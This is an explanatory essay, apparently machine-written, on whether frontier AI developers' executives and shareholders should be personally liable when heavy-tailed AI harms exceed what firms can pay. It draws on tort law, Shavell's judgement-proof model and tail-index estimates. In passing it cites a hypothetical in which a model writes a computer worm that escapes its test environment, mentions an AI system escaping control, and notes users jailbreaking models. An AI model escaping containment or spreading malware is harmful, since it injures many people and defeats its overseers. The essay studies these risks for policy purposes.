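# Personal liability for developers of high-risk AI when harms are heavy-tailed and firms cannot pay

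## Limited liability, firms that cannot pay, and heavy-tailed harm

Personal liability makes an individual answer for harm with their own property or, in criminal law, their liberty. Most people who own or run a company are not personally liable for what the company does. If a court orders the company to pay for an injury, the money comes from the company's assets and insurance, and the payments stop when those run out. For most businesses this rarely matters, because the harm they can do is small compared with what they own. It may matter a great deal for frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among them) that train the most capable general AI models. Laws often identify these developers by the computing power they use. Some of the accidents people fear from their models would cost more than any company could pay. This raises the question of whether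 the individuals behind the company should be liable for the harm themselves, and whether they would decide differently if they were.

### Liability as an incentive

The relevant law is mostly tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products. Tort law compensates victims and also gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of driving to work. The driver weighs the time saved against the expense of the trip, since both fall on the driver. The risk of hitting a pedestrian falls on someone else, which economists call an externality. A driver who expects to pay for any injury has a reason to consider that risk too, and so to slow down, leave the phone alone or skip the trip. Likewise,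 an AI company that expects to pay for harm to people who neither built nor bought its model has a reason to take more care.

Courts apply two main standards, negligence and strict liability. Defendants pay under negligence only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and under strict liability for the harm they cause however careful they were. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how the two might apply to frontier developers in the United States. Negligence is the default, and courts judge it by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom. Strict liability covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and courts hesitate to add to the list. Strict liability can be severe. *Limited Liability in Environmental Law* (Dent, 1991)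 describes an employer that was liable under the American hazardous-waste statute for its employees' illegal releases, although they had taken bribes and broken its rules.

Under negligence, a record showing that staff had noticed a danger can help the plaintiff, so van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers will avoid investigating or documenting risks. Strict liability weakens that incentive, but it may also discourage useful work that mostly benefits people other than the developer.

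### Why owners owe nothing beyond their stake

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, explain that someone who buys $100 of stock can lose only that $100, and the same is true of someone who lends the company $100. The general partners of a partnership lack this protection and may have to contribute more money.

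The usual justification for limited liability starts from a large company's need for capital from many people who do not run it. If the company's creditors could take shareholders' homes, each shareholder would have to watch the managers closely. Shareholders would also have to watch one another's wealth, because the poorer the others are, the more of an unpaid debt each would have to cover. Holding small stakes in fifty companies normally reduces risk, but without limited liability an investor could lose everything through any one of them. Shares would no longer trade at a single price, because a rich buyer would have more to lose than a poor one. Managers would also turn down risky projects with a good average return, such as new products, and Easterbrook and Fischel count this as a loss to society. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal identity for AI agents, similarly describes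 limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship.

Much of this argument works best against joint and several liability, under which a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one owner. Under pro rata liability, each owner owes only a share proportional to their holding, so the other owners' wealth doesn't matter. Carney (1998) recounts in the literature review *Limited Liability* that American Express kept unlimited pro rata liability until 1965, with as many as 25,000 shareholders, and that its shares traded normally. But the company sold travellers' cheques and credit cards, so its owners probably had little fear of a catastrophic accident claim. For decades, American bank shareholders were subject to an intermediate rule called double liability. If the bank failed, they could owe an additional amount up to the par (face) value of their shares.

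The case for limited liability is weaker when the creditor is an accident victim. A bank that lends to a risky company charges more interest or insists on conditions, so the company pays for its riskiness in advance. A stranger whom the company injures never agreed to the risk and was not paid for bearing it. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend limited liability, accept that this is a real drawback. They think insurance reduces it, because managers cannot spread their careers over many companies and so have a reason to insure the one they work for against lawsuits that could bankrupt it. They also concede that insurers will exclude very large losses, which are the kind at issue here.

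Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, go further and argue that the conventional reasons do not justify limited liability for torts. An owner who can leave accident costs with the victims will spend too little on precautions. Too much money will also flow into hazardous industries, because a business can be worth owning even when it does society more harm than good. They propose unlimited pro rata liability for shareholders, though they admit that the choice depends on facts that are hard to establish. Carney is more doubtful. Lenders who might have to share a failed company's assets with accident victims have reason to restrain the company. This gives victims some protection, but only up to the value of those assets.

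### Harm larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant judgement-proof when its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages a court could award. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers would be judgement-proof at about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can pay exactly that much and that its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $20 million. The remaining 98% is the uncovered share, the fraction of expected harm that exceeds what the liable parties can pay. A $50 million safety measure that removed the danger entirely would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $20 million, so the developer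 would lose money by paying for it.

The company also has no financial reason to contain a disaster that has already ruined it. It loses $20 billion whether the damage stops at $20 billion or grows to fifty times that. On AXRP, Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the developer, and most of the damages would go unpaid. After an even worse disaster, there might be no working court to hear the claim.

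The size of this problem depends on how the total harm divides between ordinary and extreme cases. Harm is heavy-tailed when its rare extreme cases are so large that they make up much of the average. Most pandemics, for example, kill comparatively few people, but a handful have killed tens of millions, so a single pandemic can kill more people than a great many others combined. Human heights, by contrast, have a thin tail. In a group of 1,000 adults, the tallest accounts for little more than a thousandth of the combined height.

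Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the tail index, alpha, sets how quickly large losses become rare. With an index of 2, losses at least ten times as large are a hundred times rarer. If the index is 1, they are only ten times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the average, and the average has no finite value. It is finite only when the index exceeds 1. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives this condition in its definition of fat tails.

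The shape of the tail is disputed even for pandemics, the standard example of heavy-tailed harm. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied major pandemics over about 2,500 years and estimated a tail index below 1 for deaths, which would imply an infinite mean if deaths had no upper limit. They do not conclude that the risk is infinite, since a disease cannot kill more people than exist, but they warn against comparing pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found the evidence inconclusive because distributions without a fat tail could explain the data equally well.

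There is no comparably long record of AI disasters, but we can suspect a heavy tail because some AI accidents would grow by multiplication, as epidemics do. In a hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A wrong answer to a single user is more like a car accident, because the harm does not spread. If accidents like the worm dominate, most of the expected harm could come from accidents too large for the developer to pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit would be weakest where it is most needed.

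### People whom victims can already sue

Limited liability protects owners from a company's debts, but people who commit a wrong themselves remain liable for it. A delivery driver who runs someone over, for example, is liable alongside the delivery firm. *The Curious Case of Directors' and Officers' Liability for Supervision and Management* (Petrin, 2010) shows that American courts apply the same rule to directors and to officers such as the chief executive. They are liable for torts they take part in, even if they acted for the company and gained nothing personally. Voting for a board decision that later injures someone can be enough, as can negligently failing to deal with a hazard they should have known about. In one case, a court held a company's president personally liable for more than $132 million for mismanagement. According to *What, Me Worry?* (2012), the statutes that created the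 limited liability company, a newer American business form, also left personal tort claims against its participants intact.

Directors are not normally liable merely because of their position. *Unpacking Limited Liability* (Thompson, 1994) identifies two major exceptions to the protection that shareholders and managers enjoy. First, some statutes make managers liable for specified violations by their firms. The statutes Petrin lists cover banking, food and drugs, antitrust, and other fields, and some carry criminal penalties. Second, courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", disregarding the separation between a company and its shareholders so that creditors can reach the shareholders' own assets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Canadian government guidance that directors and officers cannot escape liability by claiming not to know what the corporation was doing.

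Individuals nevertheless seldom pay out of their own pockets. A plaintiff usually has to prove personal fault, which is hard when hundreds of people contributed to a product. Fault is also hard to prove when an AI agent causes harm in a way that nobody predicted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that a developer may also argue that a user who "jailbroke" the model (tricked it out of its safeguards) broke the chain of causation. Companies may also indemnify their directors, officers or staff, which means promising to pay their legal costs and damages. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays claims made personally against a company's leaders.

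A company's bankruptcy can shield its leaders from lawsuits or expose them to more. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt, about 1,000 pending cases named its past and present directors, officers and employees, with potential claims above $230 million, and the bankruptcy court halted the suits against its managers. In other cases, Petrin points out, plaintiffs pursue individuals because the company is insolvent, particularly individuals who are wealthy or insured. An indemnity from a bankrupt company may be worth nothing, so for the largest harms a leader's protection would depend mainly on the insurance.

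### Who could pay, and in what form

Shareholders may together have the most money, but in a large public company they know little about its risks and depend on the managers to tell them. This is not true of a founder with a controlling stake. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki would place the duty on whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they owned shares.

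A parent company is in some ways the easiest party to hold liable. Easterbrook and Fischel observe that making it pay its subsidiary's debts exposes no human being to unlimited liability. Doing so also removes the incentive to put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with almost no money. But some developers have no wealthy parent company, and a large enough harm would exceed even a wealthy parent's assets.

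Directors and officers decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a product. Carney reports the standard objection to making them personally liable, which is that they are bad at bearing risk. Their careers already depend on one company, so they would become too cautious or demand very high pay. This objection is weaker when the company's own liability is far less than the harm, because extra caution is then the aim. It is still unclear how much more cautious they would become, and whether they would drop worthwhile projects along with dangerous ones.

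Individual engineers may see a fault first. They rarely decide whether to release the model, and their savings are tiny beside the possible damage.

The sanction can take several forms. Damages would do little for the victims of a catastrophe. In the illustration above, ten executives with $100 million each could add $1 billion to the developer's $20 billion, which would lower the uncovered share from 98% to 97.9%. The case for personal damages on that scale therefore has to rest on deterrence. A rule could also take back past pay, such as bonuses from the years in which the danger built up. A fine goes to the state and need not match any victim's loss. A ban from the industry takes away future earnings, so it can hurt someone with few assets. Prison can punish people regardless of their wealth, and neither their company nor an insurer can bear it for them, but criminal courts require stronger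 proof than civil ones.

### What has to hold for personal liability to work

Whichever person and sanction a legislature chooses, the threat changes a decision only if four conditions hold at once.

1. *The person foresees the liability.* Carney reports an argument by the legal scholar Alan Schwartz that many mass torts arise from harms nobody could foresee, and that strict liability cannot deter those even if it reaches the owners' whole fortunes. An executive who sincerely thinks the danger imaginary will not respond either.

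2. *The person cannot pass it on.* Indemnification and insurance both move the cost elsewhere, and so does a pay rise to compensate for the risk. There is a partial exception, which Carney takes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman: managers who rely on the company's indemnity have a reason to keep the company solvent.

3. *The person has something to lose.* Unlimited liability only moves the limit back to the point of personal bankruptcy, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge. An executive worth $100 million loses the same amount whether the harm beyond the company's means is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

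4. *The person controls the risk.* Somebody who owns a few shares through a pension fund cannot make a model safer. An engineer whose managers overrule a warning cannot either, and a penalty on that engineer would leave the decision to release the model as it was.

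## Models of a firm whose harm can exceed its assets

Economists have studied judgement-proof firms mainly with small mathematical models. Most of these models build on *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which examines how much care people and firms take when they could cause more harm than they can pay for.

### Care and activity in Shavell's model

A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, and the firm owns assets A. Under strict liability the firm owes the full harm from every accident, but it can never pay more than A. It therefore chooses x to minimise

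x + p(x) · min(h, A)

Society bears the whole harm, so the best level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x) · h. At x*, the last dollar of care lowers expected harm by one dollar, so −p′(x*) · h = 1, where p′ is the rate at which the probability changes with spending. A firm with assets A below h stops spending on care when the last dollar lowers its own expected payment by one dollar, or −p′(x) · A = 1. Because A is smaller than h, the firm spends too little. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

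Suppose an accident would cost $100 million and its probability is p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. The chance of an accident is then 10% with no care and 3.7% after the first $1 million. The best level of care is $2.3 million, which lowers the chance to 1%. Under strict liability, a firm with $30 million in assets spends $1.1 million, which leaves the chance at 3.3%. A firm with $10 million or less spends nothing.

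Negligence works better for firms in the middle of the asset range. Shavell assumes that courts set the required standard of care at x*, so a firm that spends x* owes nothing even if an accident happens. Under strict liability, the same spending would only make the firm less likely to owe damages. For a firm with $40 million in assets, meeting the negligence standard costs $2.3 million, while the cheapest way of falling short costs about $2.4 million in care and expected damages. The firm therefore meets the standard, even though its assets would cover less than half of the harm.

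| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | nothing | 10% | nothing | 10% |
| $30 million | $1.1 million | 3.3% | $1.1 million | 3.3% |
| $40 million | $1.4 million | 2.5% | $2.3 million | 1% |
| $100 million | $2.3 million | 1% | $2.3 million | 1% |

The switch comes at about $37 million. Below that, being careless and occasionally going bankrupt is cheaper than meeting the standard, and the two rules give the same result. Negligence would not get the $20 billion developer described earlier to take its $50 million safety measure, because the measure would still cost more than the $20 million the developer expects to pay in damages. The advantage of negligence also depends on courts knowing x*, which is hard for a technology with few settled safety standards.

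Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity. The firm with $30 million expects to spend $2.1 million on care and damages together, so it will enter any business that earns more than that. But the true cost, including the harm victims would bear, is $4.4 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its assets. Shavell (2005) states more generally that people whose assets are less than the potential harm engage in the harmful activity too often.

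A negligence rule does not solve this problem and can cause it even when the firm is rich. A firm that meets the standard of care spends $2.3 million on care and leaves victims to bear another $1 million of expected harm. It will therefore enter a business worth $3 million even though the business costs society $3.3 million. An AI developer faces the same kind of decision when it chooses whether to train or release a model. A court that considers only whether the developer tested the model properly may never examine that decision.

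Firms with few assets also have less reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm (one that cares only about its average outcome) therefore buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets are large enough. If a firm does insure, it takes more care when the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, insurance may make the firm less careful, since its own assets are no longer at stake.

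### Care that uses up assets and care that limits the damage

Shavell treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the firm's assets. But AI companies spend money on most of their safety work, through salaries and computing time. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that when care costs money, a firm that could go bankrupt may take too much care rather than too little.

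Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why with a simplified version of Beard's model. A firm with assets A that has spent x on care has only A − x left for victims. If an accident would bankrupt it, the firm therefore minimises x + p(x) · (A − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. If it spends another dollar on care and the accident happens anyway, the victims receive a dollar less, so a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars in expectation. This subsidy can outweigh the firm's reluctance to prevent harm it will not pay for.

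The subsidy per dollar of care equals the probability of the accident, so it hardly matters for rare disasters. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a dollar of safety spending costs the firm 99.9 cents. The algebra implies that the firm overspends only if its assets after paying for care exceed (1 − p) · h, where p is the probability of an accident at the best level of care. In the $100 million example, only a firm that starts with between about $101.3 million and $102.3 million overspends. Poorer firms still spend too little. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004), some would spend even less than in Shavell's version, because care now comes out of the same limited assets that pay damages.

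Scholars disagree about whether negligence remains the better rule. Miceli and Segerson find that it still produces the best level of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that monetary care is greater under strict liability. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, also challenges the usual ranking of the two rules and describes a case in which negligence can leave society worse off, equally well off or better off.

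A more important qualification concerns what the care achieves. In the models so far, it makes an accident less likely but does not change its size. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, also consider care that only limits the damage. They find that the firm then takes either the best level of care or none. Partly reducing a harm that would still bankrupt the firm saves it nothing. It takes the best level of care under strict liability only if

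A ≥ h(x*) + x*/p

where h(x*) is the harm that remains after the best level of care and p is now fixed.

Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening, and a $2 million containment system would reduce the harm from $1 billion to $50 million. The system is worth buying because it prevents $9.5 million of expected harm. Under the formula, however, a firm will buy it only if it has at least $250 million. A firm with $100 million could pay the reduced damages twice over, but it still would not buy the system. Its expected costs are $1 million without the system and $2.5 million with it, made up of the $2 million price and $0.5 million in expected damages. A negligence rule lowers the threshold only to $200 million.

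Many firms can both prevent accidents and limit the harm they cause. A shipowner can buy navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and lifeboats to save people after one. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that an owner with moderate assets may buy no lifeboats and too much navigation equipment, because a wreck without lifeboats would take all the owner's assets. An owner who could not pay for a wreck even with lifeboats buys no lifeboats and too little navigation equipment. Similarly, an AI developer that could not pay for even a contained accident would test its models too little before release and would have no financial reason to pay for monitoring that could stop a runaway system early.

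### How much harm lies beyond the firm's assets

Real accidents vary in size. If care changes only their probability, the firm responds to the amount it expects to pay per accident, which is the average of min(h, A). If 36% of the expected harm is uncovered, the firm therefore takes as much care as a fully solvent firm would if accidents were 36% less harmful. In the numerical example, accidents would be about 1.6 times as likely as they should be.

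For harm that follows a Pareto distribution, the uncovered share has a simple formula. Let m be the smallest accident that counts and alpha the tail index, which for now is above 1. The chance that an accident exceeds some size h is (m/h)^alpha. The average harm is

alpha · m / (alpha − 1)

To find the average harm beyond the firm's assets, add up (integrate) the chance (m/h)^alpha over every h above A. This gives

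m^alpha · A^(1 − alpha) / (alpha − 1)

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the uncovered share:

(m/A)^(alpha − 1) / alpha

If every accident causes at least $1 million in harm and the firm has $10 billion in assets, m/A is 1 in 10,000. With a tail index of 2.5, the uncovered share of expected harm is 0.00004%, so the firm's limited assets make practically no difference. With an index of 1.1, the share is about 36%, because the 1 accident in 25,000 that would exceed the firm's assets is so large.

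This also rules out the overspending that Beard found. When harm varies in size, a firm overspends on care only if the uncovered share is smaller than the probability of an accident that bankrupts it. Here the share is 36%, and the probability is below 1 in 25,000.

If the firm's leaders are personally liable and can contribute another $1 billion, the uncovered share at an index of 1.1 falls from 36.2% to 35.8%. The average accident causes $11 million of harm, and the extra billion raises the expected compensation for it by about $38,000. Halving the uncovered share would take 1,024 times the firm's original assets, or about $10 trillion. As in the earlier illustration, the case for personal liability has to rest on incentives. A billion dollars is tiny compared with the largest harms, but it may be most of what the person who approves a release owns. This formula cannot be used to determine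 whether the prospect of losing it would change that person's decision.

### Infinite averages and finite harm

The formula fails when the tail index is 1 or below, because the average harm is then infinite. With an index of 0.7, each tenfold range of accident sizes adds about twice as much expected harm as the range below it, so the total grows without limit. As larger accidents are counted, the share of expected harm that the firm's assets can cover falls toward zero, however large those assets are.

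Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that real harm always has a limit, but defend models with an infinite mean because they often fit the data better. They warn that imposing an upper limit can give unstable or misleading answers, since the result may depend heavily on the limit chosen.

Estimates of the average loss from nuclear accidents depend heavily on the assumed worst case. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) analysed the costs of 174 accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. If no accident can cost more than the one at Fukushima in 2011, their model gives an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst case is ten times costlier, the average is about $5.5 billion a year. They see no sign in the data that accident costs have reached a maximum, and they suggest that an accident that made a large city uninhabitable could cost tens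 of trillions of dollars.

The table below gives the uncovered share for the same $10 billion firm. The last column caps the cost of an accident at $100 trillion, so any larger loss under the Pareto distribution counts as $100 trillion.

| Tail index | Uncovered share with no upper limit | Uncovered share with a $100 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no finite average | 94% |
| 1.0 | no finite average | 47% |
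| 1.1 | 36% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.00004% | 0.00004% |

A limit on harm makes the average harm finite, but the firm may still be unable to pay. At a tail index of 0.7, lowering the limit to $1 trillion still leaves 76% of the harm uncovered.

### Estimating the tail from few events

The uncovered share changes enormously between an index of 1 and an index of 1.5, and a short record of accidents is rarely enough to distinguish the two. A common method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest events in the record. It divides the size of each by the size of the smallest in the group, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the inverse of that average. Chen and Wang note that analysts typically use the top 1% to 5% of the data, so a list of 200 accidents might provide only 2 to 10 usable events.

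The margin of error is then very wide. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an index of 0.4 from the five costliest nuclear accidents since 1980, with a standard error of 0.19. An index of 1.3 estimated from two dozen accidents would have a usual 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.8. At the top of that range, the $10 billion firm leaves less than 0.04% of expected harm uncovered, while at the bottom expected harm is infinite.

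Averaging past losses does not avoid the difficulty. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) shows that with a tail like that of pandemics, one can almost never learn the true mean from a sample, because the mean depends on events too rare to have happened yet. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all the accidents since 1946 that Wheatley and colleagues recorded, so leaving it out lowers the average cost of an accident by more than half.

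A good fit to past data does not prove that a Pareto distribution is the right one. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) lists many hazards for which infinite-mean models fit better overall than finite-mean ones, but says nobody can be sure that such a model generated any real dataset. The main alternative is often the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. It can produce very large losses, but its mean is always finite.

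### Evidence from comparable hazards

Chen and Wang collect published estimates of the tail index for many kinds of loss. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Ordinary insurance losses have thinner tails, and a standard Swiss solvency test for insurers uses indices between 1 and 2 for most kinds of major damage.

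Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison for AI, because malicious software spreads through shared systems. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 generally followed infinite-mean distributions, whatever the business sector. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 events that hit several organisations at once in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event by its number of victims because the claims did not show the full economic loss. Their result corresponds to a tail index of about 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is only about 5.5 times rarer.

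Henderson and colleagues nevertheless think insurers can bear the risk. They expect a loss of about $200 billion roughly once in 206 years, and point out that two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than that. They also suggest that large attacks may be self-limiting, as when companies switched off their computers to escape the NotPetya malware. The 206-year estimate is unreliable, because its standard deviation is 621 years and a lognormal distribution fits the data about as well as the one they used. Even if the estimate is right and the world's insurers could share a $200 billion loss, that loss would be ten times what a developer with $20 billion in assets could pay.

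Wheatley and colleagues find that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, while the tail became much heavier, with an index of about 0.55. They suggest that better safety systems may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, though part of the fall in the median may reflect fuller reporting of small incidents. A firm that pays only for moderate accidents would have reason to concentrate on preventing those, but the study did not test whether liability contributed to the change. If AI safety work followed the same pattern, a fall in minor incidents would provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

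The dispute described earlier about pandemics depends on a very small difference in fit. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that a Pareto tail with an index of 0.344 and a lognormal curve fit the deaths in the 72 epidemics from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* almost equally well.

Nobody has measured the tail of AI harm, so the belief that it is heavy rests on analogy with other hazards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system that escapes control with a reactor meltdown, because either could cause more harm than an industry could compensate for, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* uses the COVID-19 pandemic for comparison, because someone might use AI to spread an even more destructive virus. The pandemic cost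 the United States an estimated $16 trillion, of which a $10 billion firm could pay about 0.06%.

The right comparison depends on how AI causes harm. If most of the expected harm comes from cyberattacks or engineered diseases, a tail index below 1 is plausible, and a developer with $10 billion in assets might be unable to pay for most of it. If most of it comes from errors that do not spread, the losses may be more like ordinary insurance claims. With an index of 1.5, the same developer could pay for more than 99% of the expected harm, so its limited assets would hardly weaken its incentive to prevent harm.

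## Models of making individuals pay as well as the firm

In Shavell's model, a firm takes too little care because it can lose no more than its assets. Making its shareholders or managers pay what the firm cannot might restore the incentive to take care.

### Liability for shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman think ordinary investors could bear the unlimited pro rata liability they propose. They think damages are unlikely to exceed about five times a public company's value. At that limit, an investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, and an institution with 0.2% of its assets there would lose 1% of them. An AI disaster could be much larger. If the $20 billion developer described earlier caused $1 trillion of harm, and its shares were worth $20 billion, the small investor would owe $250,000, which is more than the whole portfolio, but the institution would lose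 only 10% of its assets. Large, diversified shareholders could therefore pay for much of the harm, even when executives could pay for very little of it.

Shareholder liability has to influence managers through the share price. Investors who might owe part of the damages would pay less for shares in a reckless company and ask for more information about its risks. Managers whose pay and jobs depend on the share price would then have a reason to be careful. Hansmann and Kraakman add that if shareholders had no influence over managers, there would be just as little point in letting accident victims take the company's own assets, since shareholders bear that loss too. Even if managers ignored the liability, less money would flow into dangerous companies.

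Easterbrook and Fischel defend limited liability partly on the grounds that it has survived even though companies can easily contract around it. Lenders to small companies often demand personal guarantees from the owners. Large companies and their lenders could do the same but don't, which Easterbrook and Fischel take as strong evidence that the rule is efficient. The argument is weak when applied to accident victims, because they take no part in those contracts.

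Unlimited liability also needs a rule about which shareholders owe the money. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable those who own shares when victims file their claims, when managers first learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves, whichever comes first. If liability instead fell on those who held shares at the court's judgement, shareholders would sell as soon as a disaster became known. Using the date of the harm would sometimes require courts to trace decades of trading, because asbestos and similar hazards injure people gradually.

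Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that capital markets would defeat any rule of unlimited shareholder liability. Investors beyond the reach of American courts would buy the shares of dangerous companies, and other investors would hold shares in safe ones. Both groups could then use financial contracts to recreate the mix of risks they had before.

*Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) identifies four ways investors might avoid personal liability for a company's harms. A company could raise most of its money from convertible bonds and other securities that resemble shares, and leave the few real shares with people who own little else. An investment bank could create a fund that held one dangerous company's shares and sold only debt and options to the public. Small investors might owe too little to be worth pursuing,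 and foreign investors might live in countries that refuse to enforce the judgement.

Hansmann and Kraakman say courts could counter the first two schemes by treating the disguised securities as shares. Congress could deal with small investors by making those who refuse to pay bear the cost of collection. Foreign investors are the hardest case. For dangerous industries, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest requiring that at least 60% of shareholders be American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that have agreed by treaty to accept the judgements. They admit that this figure is arbitrary. Carney complains that they offer no evidence for their belief that, in public companies, the benefits of pro rata liability would outweigh its added costs.

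To avoid suing hundreds of thousands of shareholders, LoPucki would pursue only the people who control the company. This approach builds on work by the legal scholar Nina Mendelson. Foreign controllers would have to accept the jurisdiction of American courts before doing business in the country, and LoPucki would ban those who left a judgement unpaid. Liability would be easier to enforce against a founder who controls an AI company than against its scattered investors, but this approach would give up most of the money that made shareholder liability attractive.

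Schley doubts that there is much of a problem to solve, and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Hansmann and Kraakman had already pointed to some. The trust that took over Johns-Manville's asbestos claims used up its $1.7 billion after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the rest were worth an estimated $6 billion. They also explain why bankruptcies may be a poor measure of unpaid harm. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of damage, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, because a trial could get them no more than $3 billion. The company then survives even though its victims recover only a quarter of their losses.

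### Penalties for the firm or for its employees

Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) found that, under some conditions, it makes no difference how the law divides pollution penalties between a firm and its employees, because they can offset the division by adjusting pay. Suppose a shortcut by an engineer adds $10,000 to the expected fine. If the firm owes the fine, it can cut the engineer's expected pay by $10,000 for taking the shortcut. If the engineer owes it, the engineer will refuse the shortcut unless the firm pays $10,000 more. Either way, the shortcut happens only if it is worth more than $10,000 to the two of them together.

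This result requires that the firm can tie pay to what the engineer does, and that whoever owes the fine can pay it. When an individual has too little money for a fine to work, Segerson and Tietenberg consider prison a second-best alternative. Prison is expensive because the state has to run it, the prisoner's working time is lost, and the legal process costs more.

A catastrophe that bankrupts the firm violates the second condition for everyone involved, and an executive's own money adds very little to the total they can lose.

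Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give a different reason for punishing employees directly. A firm that is liable for harm wants its staff to be careful, but the harshest penalty it can impose on a careless employee is usually dismissal. Suppose a job is worth $500,000 more to an employee than the next best one, and a shortcut that saves the employee $10,000 of effort adds 1% to the chance of an accident. The shortcut raises the employee's expected loss from dismissal by only $5,000, so the employee takes it. If the employee would give up $2 million to avoid a prison sentence, the threat of prison adds $20,000 to that expected loss, and the employee takes care.

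The argument is strongest when employees take risks that the firm does not want. It applies less directly when a firm wants its staff to take the risk because victims would bear most of the harm. But the firm's own discipline is even weaker in that case. Before any harm occurs, it does not want to punish staff for taking the risk, and after a catastrophe it may no longer exist to dismiss anyone.

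*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses how penalties on the firm can also discourage it from looking for its own wrongdoing. Suppose an internal audit would halve the chance of a violation from 10% to 5%, but raise the chance that the authorities learn of a violation from 20% to 60%. If the fine is $100 million, the firm can expect to pay $2 million on average without the audit and $3 million with it. The firm is therefore better off skipping an audit that would prevent half of the violations.

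Arlen and Kraakman favour lower penalties for firms that monitor their staff and report what they find. In the example, cutting the fine to $50 million for a firm that audits would lower its expected fine to $1.5 million, so an audit that cost less than $500,000 would pay for itself. Hamdani and Klement also find that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, such as the accountants Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring.

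Personal liability can create the same problem among directors, since a director who is liable only for known dangers has a reason not to ask about them. Coffee (2022) opposes relying on individual prosecutions alone because, although executives can be deterred, senior ones are hard to identify and prosecute. Corporate liability gives the firm a reason to report itself and hand over those responsible.

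### An executive who can release or delay

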